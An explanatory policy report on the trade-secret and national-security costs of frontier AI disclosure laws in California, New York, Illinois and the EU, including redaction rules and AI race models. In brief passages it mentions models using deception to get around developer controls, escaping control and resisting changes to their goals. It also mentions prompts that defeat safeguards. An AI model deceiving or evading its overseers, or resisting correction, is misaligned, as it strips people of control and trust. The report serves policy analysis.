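# Trade-secret and national-security costs of frontier AI disclosure requirements

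## What developers must disclose and what counts as a secret

Frontier AI disclosure requirements are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish, or file with a government office, information about how they test those models, what dangers they find and what data they train on. Opponents argue that this information is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that publishing it also helps foreign rivals of the United States. Supporters answer that companies may redact sensitive passages, file the most sensitive material confidentially and publish summaries instead of data. Some supporters also argue that the public should have facts relevant to mass-casualty risks even when those facts are commercially valuable to the company.

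In California, the two camps were roughly advocacy groups and trade associations. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's main frontier AI law, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. The split does not follow party lines neatly, though. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy.

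### The laws and their status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An older California statute, AB 2013, has no compute or revenue threshold. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it requires the developer of any generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it. That duty began on 1 January 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in court.

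New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than California's law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the General Assembly sent to the governor on 26 June 2026, is now law and takes effect on the same day. Its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

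The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on and keep technical documentation, including an account of design choices and training methods. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, can request this documentation. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter commits signatories with the most powerful models to send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model.

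No federal statute in the United States imposes comparable duties or overrides the state ones, though that may change. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed in November 2026 that stricter state laws should survive. California is meanwhile considering further legislation. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that the state published recommendations on 18 November, including safety and security standards.

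### What goes to whom

The broadest public document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state laws define that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Large developers must post the framework on their websites, review it yearly and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside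 the company. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which could reveal more of the developer's methods.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Every developer must state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of that is secret from customers. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part and other steps taken under the framework. A system card, the long technical document that many companies already issue at launch, satisfies the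 duty if it contains these items. None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish test questions, raw model outputs, source code or model weights.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, meaning employees' use of a model before, or instead of, its public release. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. They are not published and are exempt from state public-records laws.

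Incident reports also go to officials, and they are short. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

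On a plain reading, a foreign intelligence service's theft of the weights would not trigger the first item if nobody was hurt. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three shorten the limit to 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Each state will compile a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois report may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. The other two states have the same rule.

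California and the EU both require developers to publish documentation about their training data. California's AB 2013 lists twelve categories of information, and the EU provides a template for a summary. Neither requires them to publish the datasets themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance, starting in 2028. The auditor will see unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, copy nothing and take no notes. The company must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions. New York and Illinois also require a filed statement of ownership and contacts, which has little to do with technology.

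### What makes information a trade secret

All three state acts let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but none defines the term. Its meaning comes from general trade-secret law, which consists of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 at the federal level, state versions of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in California and Illinois, and court decisions in New York. The wording of the tests varies, but Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, summarizes them as secrecy and value. A court would divide these into more specific requirements.

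Almost any kind of information can be a trade secret, such as a formula, a procedure, a customer list, or a plan. It must not already be public, and its owner must have taken reasonable care to keep it secret, for instance with access controls and confidentiality agreements, though perfect security isn't required. It must also have commercial value because others lack it. Federal law adds that outsiders must not be able to work the information out readily by proper means, such as taking a product apart. California's legislature left that requirement out of its definition.

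An AI company's trade secrets can cover much more than model weights and algorithms. Hattingh's list includes model architecture, training data, system prompts, computing resources, research ideas and business strategy. The proportions in which a company mixes its data sources would easily qualify. So would the knowledge that a training method does not work, which no product contains but which could save a rival months of research. Hattingh even includes the fact that a developer is pursuing, or has reached, a particular capability. Safety work can qualify too, and he imagines a new and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. Companies in other industries have made similarly broad claims over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that US courts have used in sentencing.

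Information that a company has already posted is not secret, so the frameworks that the major developers published voluntarily before SB 53 cannot be trade secrets in their published form. Confidential information can also fail to qualify as a trade secret if no competitor would gain from it. But courts usually settle such questions only when somebody sues, and until then a company has good reason to treat a doubtful item as protected.

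Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection, because secrecy is part of the definition. A patent holder, by contrast, publishes the invention and keeps the exclusive right to it for a term of years. The owner of a trade secret has no right against someone who reads it on the owner's own website. A court can order a thief to stop using stolen information, but it cannot make published information secret again. Publishing too much is therefore irreversible, whereas a company that redacts too much can release the passage later. Disclosure to a person bound to confidence, such as an auditor or an official, does not end protection.

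The claim that a capability is itself a secret depends heavily on whether the model has been released. Customers and competitors can test a released model, so a summary of its dangerous capabilities mostly confirms what they could find out themselves, though less so where safeguards block the dangerous answers. Before release, only the company knows what the model can do. The state laws largely follow this division, with companies publishing summaries of results about released models and sending results about models in internal use to a government office.

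### Three meanings of "national-security information"

The state acts also do not define "national security", which they list as a ground for redaction alongside "cybersecurity" and "public safety". People debating disclosure use the phrase to mean three different things.

Federal law already punishes the unauthorized release of classified information, and export controls require a license before certain technology reaches foreign nationals. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive covered access to the models, not documents about them. Little of what the state laws require developers to disclose would be classified. The most likely exception is information from testing for weapons risks with federal agencies, which several developers now do before release.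 Even then, all three acts permit redactions made to comply with federal law.

A different kind of information consists of details that help an attacker, such as the layout of the defenses around a set of weights, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or the exact step at which a model becomes useful to someone making a pathogen. A criminal or a terrorist could use these details to cause harm as easily as a state could, whether or not the details have commercial value. All three acts require a framework that covers weight security, and that framework comes closest to disclosing this kind of information.

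The last meaning, which is the broadest and most disputed, is facts useful to a rival state. A government trying to catch up would want to know how close an American company is to some capability, how much computing power it used and which training methods worked. No general law forbids a company from publishing such facts, and companies announce some of them at product launches. They overlap with trade secrets, because a method that would help a competitor in California would usually help one in Beijing. The difference is that the country, as well as the company, can bear the loss. A company can choose to give away its own secret, as it does when it publishes a research paper, but it has no reason to consider the country's loss if the secret also helped keep the country ahead.

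The exposure from each type of information, supposing that it became public without redaction, looks roughly like this:

| Information | Who receives it | Trade-secret cost if public | National-security cost if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Public | Low for general procedures; higher for a novel test method | Low, except for details of how the company guards its weights |
| Basic facts about a released model | Public | Almost none | Almost none |
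| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public, at release | Low to moderate: hints at test methods | Moderate if specific enough to guide an attacker |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | State agency | High: unreleased capabilities | High: how far ahead a developer is |
| Incident reports | State agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General | Usually low | High while the weakness remains open |
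| Training-data documentation | Public | Low for general categories; high for exact sources and proportions | Low for general categories |
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office, on request | High: design choices and training methods | Moderate to high, for the same reason |
| Audit working papers (Illinois, from 2028) | Auditor, under confidentiality terms | High | High where they cover security |
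| Model weights | Nobody, under the three state acts | Very high | Very high |

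## The argument that disclosure gives away proprietary methods

The economic case against mandatory publication is that progress in AI comes from know-how that is expensive to acquire, and secrecy is often the only legal protection for it. Once a company publishes that know-how, rivals can use it without paying, so a company that expects to have to publish its next discovery will spend less on looking for it. This argument applies to disclosure laws only if the documents they require actually contain such know-how, a premise that opponents of these laws defend less often.

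### Why AI companies depend on secrecy

Much of what makes one AI model better than another is hard to patent because it is hard to describe as an invention. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, attributes progress mainly to better data curation, heavy spending on computing power, management techniques and technical know-how. A patent applicant must define the invention specifically and cannot patent an "abstract" idea, which Musser says includes the description of a new algorithm or model architecture. A rule of thumb about which web pages to discard before training might save a company millions of dollars and still fail both tests. Even with a patent, the company would have to publish the method, and it would have trouble finding out whether a rival was using it inside a private data center.

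Copyright protects the code that engineers write only as text, so a rival who learns what the code does and writes a new version does not infringe it. Protection for model weights is weaker, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office also holds that the outputs of AI systems cannot be copyrighted without sufficient human authorship.

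Trade-secret law covers all of this, including improvements that are too small or too vague to patent. Because publication ends that protection, AI companies rely heavily on employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements. Musser adds that outsiders can learn a lot about a model from very little. They can train a smaller model on its answers (distillation), or use targeted queries to find out whether particular data was in its training set (membership inference). Both techniques work through the product, so a safety document would help little with either. However, a list of a developer's data sources would shorten the search for anyone attempting membership inference.

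### What publication does to the return on research

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic account of why markets produce too little research. Information costs a lot to discover and very little to copy, so the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Arrow also described a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information, which is that buyers cannot know its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A firm can avoid these problems by keeping the information secret and using it to raise its own profits, as AI developers do with their training methods. A law that forces them to publish those methods removes that option.

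Some economists think Arrow overstated the paradox. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can know in advance whether information is relevant, and are instead uncertain whether the seller has it and will hand it over honestly. If that is right, a developer could license a method under a confidentiality agreement without revealing it first. But this works only while the method is secret, since buyers have little reason to pay for a method posted on a public website.

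The size of the loss depends mostly on how much sooner publication lets rivals catch up. Suppose a company spends $30 million finding a method that is worth $5 million a month until its rivals have it too. If the rivals need twelve months to find it themselves, the method earns the company $60 million. If a published document cuts that to four months, it earns $20 million, which is less than it cost to find. In general, the loss is the method's monthly value multiplied by the number of months that publication saves the rivals. The loss is almost zero if rivals would have found the method within weeks or cannot copy it from a description. Arrow himself expected secrets to leak, because using information reveals part of it and employees take it with them to new jobs. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast AI methods spread without disclosure.

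Opponents of disclosure seldom mention the other half of Arrow's analysis: once information exists, it is efficient to give it to everyone, and a company that keeps it secret leaves it underused. Developers who cannot read about a rival's failed training method may pay to repeat the failure. Arrow's paper therefore supports the claim that forced publication weakens the incentive to discover things, but it doesn't show that publication does more harm than good. For safety methods, the benefit of wide use is probably larger than usual, because a catastrophe caused by the least careful developer would hurt everybody, though the company that paid for the method would still bear the loss from publishing it.

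### What a safety document could give away

Descriptions of tests carry the clearest risk of giving away proprietary methods. Hattingh gives the example of a test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise. In a hypothetical version, a developer wants to know whether its model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A trial with real people in a real laboratory would take months. After trying dozens of alternatives, the developer discovers that a ten-minute automated puzzle predicts the trial's result. A rival who reads one sentence identifying the puzzle can skip that expensive search, build a version within a week, and test every new model in an afternoon.

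The developer seems to have no useful partial description to publish. If it identifies the puzzle, it loses the advantage, but if it writes only that it uses "an automated proxy", readers cannot judge whether the test is any good. Hattingh concludes that the company might redact the entire procedure and still comply fully with the law.

Most test procedures aren't like this. If a developer reports that it paid two hundred virologists to write and grade questions, a competitor who reads the report still has to pay two hundred virologists. Publication is much more dangerous when a method's value lies in an idea that fits into a sentence than when it lies in the work of carrying it out. Data curation, computing power and management, which Musser says drive AI progress, are mostly work, so this part of the case for secrecy undercuts the claim that a general description gives much away.

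Capability thresholds, the points at which a company treats a model as dangerous, can reveal its plans. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes two examples. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google stated that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that revisions in the following months might reach the critical level. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI stated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A competitor could learn from either document what the company expected to build next, and roughly when. But both companies published these statements voluntarily, which suggests they thought the information would be of little use to rivals or that the benefits of candor outweighed the harm.

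Descriptions of safeguards raise a similar problem. Customers dislike a model that refuses harmless requests or answers slowly, so a filter that stops dangerous requests without these drawbacks is a commercial asset. A developer can disclose that it has such a filter without losing this advantage, but explaining why the filter works could give much of it away.

According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, industry groups fear that competitors could use detailed training-data disclosures under California's AB 2013 to reverse engineer training strategies or repeat them with similar datasets. The statute asks for, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the purpose of any cleaning, and the dates when the developer first used the data. But it calls for only a "high-level summary" and does not define how much detail that means. OpenAI and Anthropic responded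 with general categories, such as public internet data and data from partners, and neither identified a specific dataset.

Some facts become revealing only in combination. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Anyone who knows two of these three numbers can estimate the third: the operations used to train a model, the tokens (short pieces of text) it processed in training, and its weights. A company that disclosed 3 × 10^26 operations and 5 × 10^13 tokens would in effect reveal that its model has about a trillion weights. The estimate is rough because it leaves out later rounds of training and, for models that use only some of their weights on each token, counts only the active ones. None of the three state frontier acts requires companies to disclose the number of operations or tokens. AB 2013 requires the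 number of data points but allows ranges, and if the range spans a factor of ten, so does the estimate.

A skilled rival could still piece together other fragments of information. Large developers must publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, so a competitor can compare versions and check the changes against job advertisements, prices and its own experiments. This risk is the hardest to assess because each fragment looks harmless to the official who asks for it.

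Martinez (2025) points out that developers also often license proprietary information from partners under nondisclosure agreements, and that SB 53's redaction right applies only to published documents. The redaction clause refers to "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a partner's. The risk looks small in practice, because the developer writes the summaries it files with the state and can usually leave out a partner's details.

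### Who made the argument, and what lawmakers changed

The fullest public version of the industry's case is in the letters against SB 53. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol describing their testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", and to publish the results of their risk assessments, including those for models used internally.

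The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that publishing this much "erodes a developer's ability to maintain a competitive edge". It objected even to the redaction rule, which requires a company to describe the character of what it removed and justify removing it. It argued that such a note could itself expose business strategy. The argument has some merit, because if a company reports that it has removed a new method for making tests cheaper, its rivals learn that such a method exists.

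The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups focused on security but also asked for the right to redact "other confidential or proprietary information". They added that a published protocol could lock a developer into a safeguard after a better one became available.

Lawmakers rewrote much of the bill before it passed. The second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the 11 September hearing, lists the changes. Several of them directly addressed these objections.

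| Objection | July 2025 bill | Version that became law |
|---|---|---|
| The safety document needs too much detail | "Specific detail" on each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Full test results go too far | Publish the results of risk assessments | Publish summaries; a system card is enough |
| Internal-use assessments expose unreleased work | Publish on the company's website | File a summary with the state in confidence |
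| Whistleblower protection for contractors endangers secrets | Covers contractors | Covers only certain employees |
| The grounds for redaction are too narrow | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance | Unchanged |
| Explaining redactions gives hints to rivals | Explanation required as far as the reasons for redacting permit | Unchanged |

The trade groups acknowledged the improvements but kept their position of "oppose unless amended". In their September letter, they argued that the law should exempt confidential or proprietary information from disclosure instead of making companies justify redactions. This would have changed little for genuine trade secrets, which a developer may already leave out as long as it says so. But a company can mark almost any document confidential, so a right to withhold confidential information would have let developers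 largely decide what to publish. The letters, as the committee reprinted them, give no example of a specific method that the bill would have exposed.

Google made this argument about the European Union's rules when it agreed to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Euronews (2025) quoted its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, as warning that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development". He did not identify the requirements in that sentence, and he said the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier drafts had. Since the most sensitive documentation goes to the AI Office, not the public, the main risk there is a leak. Google's decision to sign suggests that it found the exposure tolerable, at least compared with proving compliance some other way. xAI was more critical, supporting the Code reluctantly and calling parts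 of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market group, argues that people who propose risk-based AI rules undercount the costs of those rules, such as the forced disclosure of trade secrets. In comments to the White House science office, ICLE recommended "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence accumulates, because the costs of regulation may be irreversible. This reasoning is strong for trade secrets, since publishing one can hardly be undone, but much weaker for documents that contain no secrets. ICLE's remarks also concern AI regulation generally, not the text of SB 53.

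### How much safety information is competitive information

The argument above depends on its fifth premise, that safety information and competitive information largely overlap. The evidence from existing laws is mostly against it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. Companies that compete this hard don't normally give away valuable methods. Musser expects disclosure laws to conflict with trade secrets eventually, but concedes that most current proposals are too general to affect any. He also reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused to block AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that the law's requirements threatened a trade secret, a decision that xAI has appealed.

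Voluntary publication is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a company that publishes by choice decides what to include and can stop when a method becomes valuable. Anthropic warned in its letter that without a law, developers might cut back their disclosures "in order to compete", which implies that disclosure puts them at some disadvantage. A mandate reduces that disadvantage by binding competitors too, but smaller frontier developers can still read every large company's framework without publishing their own.

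Developers' best answer is that the overlap between testing for danger and improving models grows as models become more capable. A test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack without supervision measures the same planning and use of software tools that paying customers want. To run it properly, testers must draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing that also help build a better product. A good test can also be used to train the next model. On this view, a company that describes in detail how it tests for danger also reveals part of how it makes its models more capable.

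That is a good reason to protect the details of tests and the techniques used in them. It is a much weaker objection to publishing what a company found and what it will do about it, which is most of what SB 53 requires. Hattingh's example remains the difficult exception, because its finding makes little sense without the method. Such cases are more likely in New York, which has a detailed-framework requirement close to the one California's legislature removed after the industry objected.

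## The argument that disclosure helps foreign rivals

Opponents of disclosure also want lawmakers to consider that it could reduce the United States' lead over foreign rivals, a loss that companies have little reason to consider themselves. They worry that rivals may copy published methods, that thieves and attackers may learn from descriptions of security and safeguards, that reports on dangerous capabilities may teach people how to misuse models, and that news of a capability may push a rival government into a race. A redaction that addresses one of these worries may not address another. For instance, cutting a training method from a report does not hide how capable the model is.

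### Methods copied abroad

At a hearing in May 2025, Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on intellectual property and AI, said that Congress could not require companies to disclose trade secrets or proprietary datasets "under the guise of transparency" (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, hearing record, 2025). He thought such disclosures would discourage innovation and give an advantage to adversaries "who do not play by the same rules". He also said that American companies that assert their rights in Chinese courts wait indefinitely for a hearing.

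Existing controls do little to keep a published method from foreign rivals. Theodore Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer, notes in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) that US restrictions on foreign investment apply to transactions, and nobody needs a transaction to download open-source software. Nobody needs one to read a method in a public report either.

The worry is most serious for methods that save computing power. Helen Toner, of CSET, a Georgetown University center on security and emerging technology, told the hearing that access to advanced chips was the biggest American advantage, and that the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had named it as his main limitation. For a laboratory short of chips, a published method that halves the computing needed for a training run would help as much as doubling its chips. Disclosing such methods could undo part of what export controls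 on chips achieve.

That argument applies to training methods and datasets, which the state frontier acts do not require companies to publish. California's SB 53 was also still months from its final form when Issa spoke. The argument applies more strongly to the European Union, where the AI Office can require companies to describe their training methods, though it must keep the descriptions confidential. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that regulators outside the United States have little incentive to protect American companies' advantage.

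Secrecy also has drawbacks. Massey attributes American dominance in AI largely to forty years of unregulated open-source culture, which let developers build on one another's work. Federal action in 2026, such as June's export-control directive on two Anthropic models, has focused on the models themselves.

### Security details as a guide for attackers

Villasenor's main example was an October 2023 executive order, no longer in force, that would have required some AI companies to report to the federal government on how they protected their model weights. He predicted that foreign spies would hack the government's files, which would become "a target list for cyber espionage". His objection applies to confidential filing as well as publication, so it is broader than most complaints about disclosure.

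The argument that disclosure helps foreign rivals is strongest for model weights, because a thief who has the weights has the finished model and does not need the methods behind it. If a model would cost a rival $1 billion to reproduce, and a published document raises the chance of theft from 5% to 6%, the document adds $10 million to the expected loss, not counting any harm to the country.

Attackers can also learn from what a document leaves out. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in the national-security outlet War on the Rocks, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) recounts an attack, described by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that reconstructs a small model's design from the power consumption of the hardware running it. If a company describes its defenses against hackers and disloyal employees at length but never mentions power consumption or electromagnetic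 signals, a spy has reason to try those first.

A general description reveals much less. An intelligence service would already expect that few employees can copy the weights and that each copy needs two approvals, so it gains little from reading this. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, and try to make it secure anyway. Filters that stop users from getting dangerous answers are more fragile, since someone who knows what a filter detects can word a request to avoid it. However, anyone with an account can probe a released model's filters without reading a report.

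Customers, allied governments and other laboratories also use security information to judge whether a company protects its models adequately and to copy defenses that work. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Nicholas Andersen, a former federal cybersecurity official, warned about Chinese espionage in stronger terms than most witnesses, but he still wanted American AI companies to disclose foreign ownership or influence. He also pointed to a 2015 statute that encourages companies to share threat information with the government. Asked about transparency rules generally, he favored deciding which facts matter in high-risk areas over requiring "full openness".

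Arnold accepts the case for transparency but thinks transparency is far from enough. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a federal requirement to disclose safety evaluations and plans for limiting risk. Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he argues that disclosure cannot stop Chinese intelligence services from stealing a model or sabotaging a data center. He compares advanced AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, and thinks it is reckless to leave their defense to commercial companies. He adds that secure data centers and trustworthy supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

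He would sort models into three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal public disclosure.
- Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for weights, novel algorithms and model designs.
- High-risk models would need government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that made the models and the methods of building them state secrets.

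A model's place would depend on factors such as its ability to plan and make decisions on its own, its tendency to resist changes to its goals, and its military uses.

The proposal supports adding security to disclosure in the lower tiers. In the top tier, security and disclosure would conflict over methods but perhaps not over conclusions, since a government can classify how a model works and still let the company announce that the model has crossed a danger threshold. But classification also gives officials a reason to withhold the conclusions, and Arnold's own scholarship on overclassification suggests that they often would.

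### Reports that teach misuse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. A dangerous-capability evaluation can create one because its purpose is to find out how a model could help someone do serious harm.

More detailed disclosures are more hazardous. A bare conclusion, such as a finding that a model gives trained biologists significant help, mostly tells a malicious reader which model to try. A breakdown of results by task shows which obstacles the model can best help the reader overcome. Publishing the questions that drew out the best answers, or the tricks that got past the safeguards, amounts to giving instructions. The problem is permanent with an open-weight model because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

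Some supporters of disclosure accept part of this argument. Toner, who argued for public reporting on tests, said at the House Judiciary Committee hearing that results on cyberattack capabilities might be an exception. She suggested that if a model makes power grids or hospitals easier to attack, the company might tell the government before it tells the public.

She said the public might not learn of these results "immediately." Delay works well for software, where researchers commonly give a vendor time to repair a flaw before announcing it. Once users install the repair, the report does little harm. Most biological weaknesses have no equivalent repair, so a passage that would help someone make a pathogen is about as dangerous two years later. A single time limit for withholding evaluation details would therefore be too long for many cyber findings and too short for most biological ones.

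Warnings also have to reach the people who can act on them. A company that sells synthetic DNA may need to screen its orders differently if models have begun to help with a particular kind of work, and software maintainers in allied countries need to know which kinds of flaws models now find easily. Officials could brief the largest of these organizations privately, but they would not know about all of them, and small ones would probably hear last. Publishing only the general conclusion carries the least hazard and is often enough for defenders to start preparing.

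Foreign armed forces might also read test reports to look for biases they could exploit. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said his laboratory had tested models, including DeepSeek's, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios with about 66,000 questions and answers. DeepSeek's model tended to recommend escalation and showed bias against the United States and Britain. Jensen called such bias a weakness that Americans could exploit. If American officials relied on American models, a rival could use published evaluations to find similar weaknesses in them. But Jensen's laboratory found these tendencies by testing the model itself, which suggests that a foreign government doesn't need a company's report to study a model it can use.

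### When news of a capability starts a race

The last worry is that disclosure could push foreign rivals to move faster even if they copy or steal nothing. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, its competitors feel pressure to respond quickly and often cut short planned safety evaluations. A government that learns what a foreign model can do might hurry its own program in the same way.

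The best-known model of this problem suggests that secrecy can make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

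score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The laggard can win only by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. It will do that only while winning at the lower level is worth more to it than losing, which means while its own safety is above (1 − e) times the leader's. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the laggard from overtaking:

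s(leader) = Δ + (1 − e) × s(leader), so s(leader) = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 1 or more takes no risk. Close races are more dangerous, provided both sides know they are close.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can afford precautions, while a weak one gambles. A reckless winner then appears only when both teams are weak. Once capability matters much more than corner-cutting, that happens less often than two teams being close, so knowing about rivals raises the risk. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, neither can tell whether a gamble would pay, and both are more careful. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

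| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, wide range of capability (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals, narrow range (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

In all three conditions the most capable team wins, so the teams add danger by cutting corners without changing who gets the AI.

The middle column supports opponents of disclosure, while the right-hand column, where public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, supports its advocates. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to share information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements. No law could produce the safest condition, in which teams do not know their own capabilities, because a developer has to measure its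 model's abilities to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Adding luck to the model

A later model changes the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider two states and give the weaker one some chance of winning by luck. Where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, as before, its chance of winning is:

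P(state 1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". When *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model. The side with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

Secrecy is no longer generally safer when luck affects who wins the race. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and less dangerous when decisiveness is lower and luck matters more. In a race that depends heavily on luck, two states that know they are close in capability gain little by cutting corners, so they mostly don't. When states cannot see each other's capabilities, a weak one suspects it is behind and cuts corners. Emery-Xu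 and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance in a test of its own. This raises the risk whether capabilities are public or private, because each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

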